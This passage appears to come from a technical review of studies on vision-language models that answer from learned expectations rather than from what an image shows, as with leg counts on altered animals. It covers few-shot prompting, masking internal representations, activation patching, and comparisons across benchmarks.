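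The questions were neutral, such as "Count the legs of this animal." On average, the five models were right for 1.01% of the birds and 2.50% of the mammals. Across all seven kinds of picture, accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. Image generators produced only the animals and the altered logos. Code produced the flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, so editing artefacts can't explain the failures on those pictures.

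All five models scored 100% on ordinary versions of the familiar subjects. This shows that they had learned facts about the subjects, but not that they could count, since a model can recall that dogs have four legs without using the image. The wrong answers are also ambiguous. An answer of "four" for a five-legged dog could result from missing a leg while counting or from not counting at all.

Two further results suggest that models' expectations influence their answers. Hiding the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered it by 2 to 6 points, though neither edit changed the number of stripes.

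The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues separates the two explanations more directly. They put solved examples in the prompt, such as other animals labeled with the correct number of legs. If a model can't count legs, a few examples should not help much. If it can count but relies on the usual number instead, the examples might lead it to count the legs in the picture. The earlier comparison of altered and ordinary pictures showed that the largest model improved almost entirely on the altered ones.

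Models from other families improved too. With 16 examples, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5% on the combined set of ordinary and altered pictures, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 75.2% to 86.6%. The smallest Qwen3-VL models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures.

But about half of the examples, where possible, showed altered objects, so they also gave the model reason to expect oddities. A model that guessed unusual answers more often would gain on altered pictures and lose on ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL 32B showed some of this pattern in leg counting, where it gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. The loss is much smaller than the gain, though, so guessing probably explains only part of the improvement.

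Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without any examples. They used a decoding method to find the parts of the model's internal representation of the picture that stood for the animal, such as "peacock", and hid those parts while the model answered. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen parts worked less well on all five tasks. The decoding method's labels are approximate, but the result fits what Vo and colleagues found when they hid backgrounds. In both studies, models counted better when fewer cues identified the object.

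Apart from the effect of expectations, the models seem to be unreliable at counting more than a handful of objects, and examples don't fix that. Examples helped less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. For 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number, the gains were erratic, and accuracy fell for some counts.

Newer closed models have the same weakness. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. These scores aren't evidence of progress since Vo and colleagues' 17.05%, because the test format affects the results. Many of the questions were yes/no or multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, but the prompts drew attention to what is usual before asking about the picture, which makes the test harder. Crops and enlarged views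 of the altered part helped the two closed models, but they barely helped several open models or lowered their accuracy.

Ding and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they changed the number of axles on vehicles. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 69.0% of the original pictures and 34.5% of the edited ones. They report 48 samples, but neither percentage is possible with 48 pictures (20 and 10 out of 29 would fit), so it is unclear how many the comparison covers.

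### Tracing an attribute through the model

The studies described so far compare only a model's inputs and outputs. In *V-SEAM*, Wang and colleagues (not the team that used solved examples) used edits to find where a model processes an attribute. They tested LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with 7 billion parameters, on 12,647 questions with two possible answers, including 1,500 about colour and 1,300 about material.

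Their method is activation patching. Suppose the question is "Is the bus red?" and the editor has turned a red bus green. The researchers run the model on both pictures and save its internal values. Then they run it on the green bus again, but at one layer they replace some of the values with those from the red bus. If $\ell$ is the model's raw score for "yes" on the green bus and $\hat\ell$ is the score after the replacement, the effect of that layer is

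$$\Delta\ell = \hat\ell - \ell$$

If the score rises from 1.0 to 3.1 (invented figures), the effect is 2.1. A large effect suggests that the replaced values carry the information about colour.

Both models connected the words of the question with objects in roughly layers 5 to 10, and with attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. Attention modules, which move information between words and parts of the picture, mostly carried cues such as colour. In later layers, the modules that process each position separately had more influence on the final "yes" or "no".

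The researchers also looked for attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) that help or harm performance. Disabling the ten most helpful heads in LLaVA lowered its accuracy on attribute questions from 77.49% to 75.01%, while disabling ten random heads left it at 77.46%. So the helpful heads matter, but the model keeps most of its ability without them. Disabling the ten most harmful heads raised accuracy to 81.75%, and strengthening the helpful heads while weakening the harmful ones raised it to 82.79%. According to its formula, the search used only the original pictures, so the edits support the findings about layers but not those about heads.

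The choice of questions also limits the findings about layers. Wang and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered correctly for the original picture and gave a different answer after the edit. When the edit turns a red bus green, the new answer is correct. Their results therefore describe how information flows when a model responds to an edit, but can't explain why another model still reports strings on a solid racket.

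### How far the results can be compared

GLM-4.6V did better than Qwen3-VL-8B in both VisualFLIP and EDCT-Bench. The difference was large in VisualFLIP, where the collapse rate was 26.6% for GLM-4.6V and 52.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. In EDCT-Bench, their answers fitted the first edit at rates of 0.67 and 0.62, with overlapping intervals. The gap may be smaller partly because EDCT-Bench accepts an unchanged answer when other evidence supports it. The two models also faced different edits there, because each edit comes from the model's own explanation. A model that cites large, obvious details may get easier edits than one that cites small ones.

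How familiar the answer is probably explains more of the spread between studies. Most of VisualFLIP's counting problems have no well-known answer, unlike the number of legs on a dog. GPT-5.5's collapse rate of 3.7% after the count is changed therefore doesn't conflict with the near-total failure of older models on five-legged mammals.

VisualFLIP tests the newest models of these studies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but their makers have since released newer ones. The leg-counting results cover closed models from 2025 and open models up to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Testing the latest closed models on Vo and colleagues' altered animal pictures would show whether the models' low collapse rates extend to pictures that contradict what they have learned.
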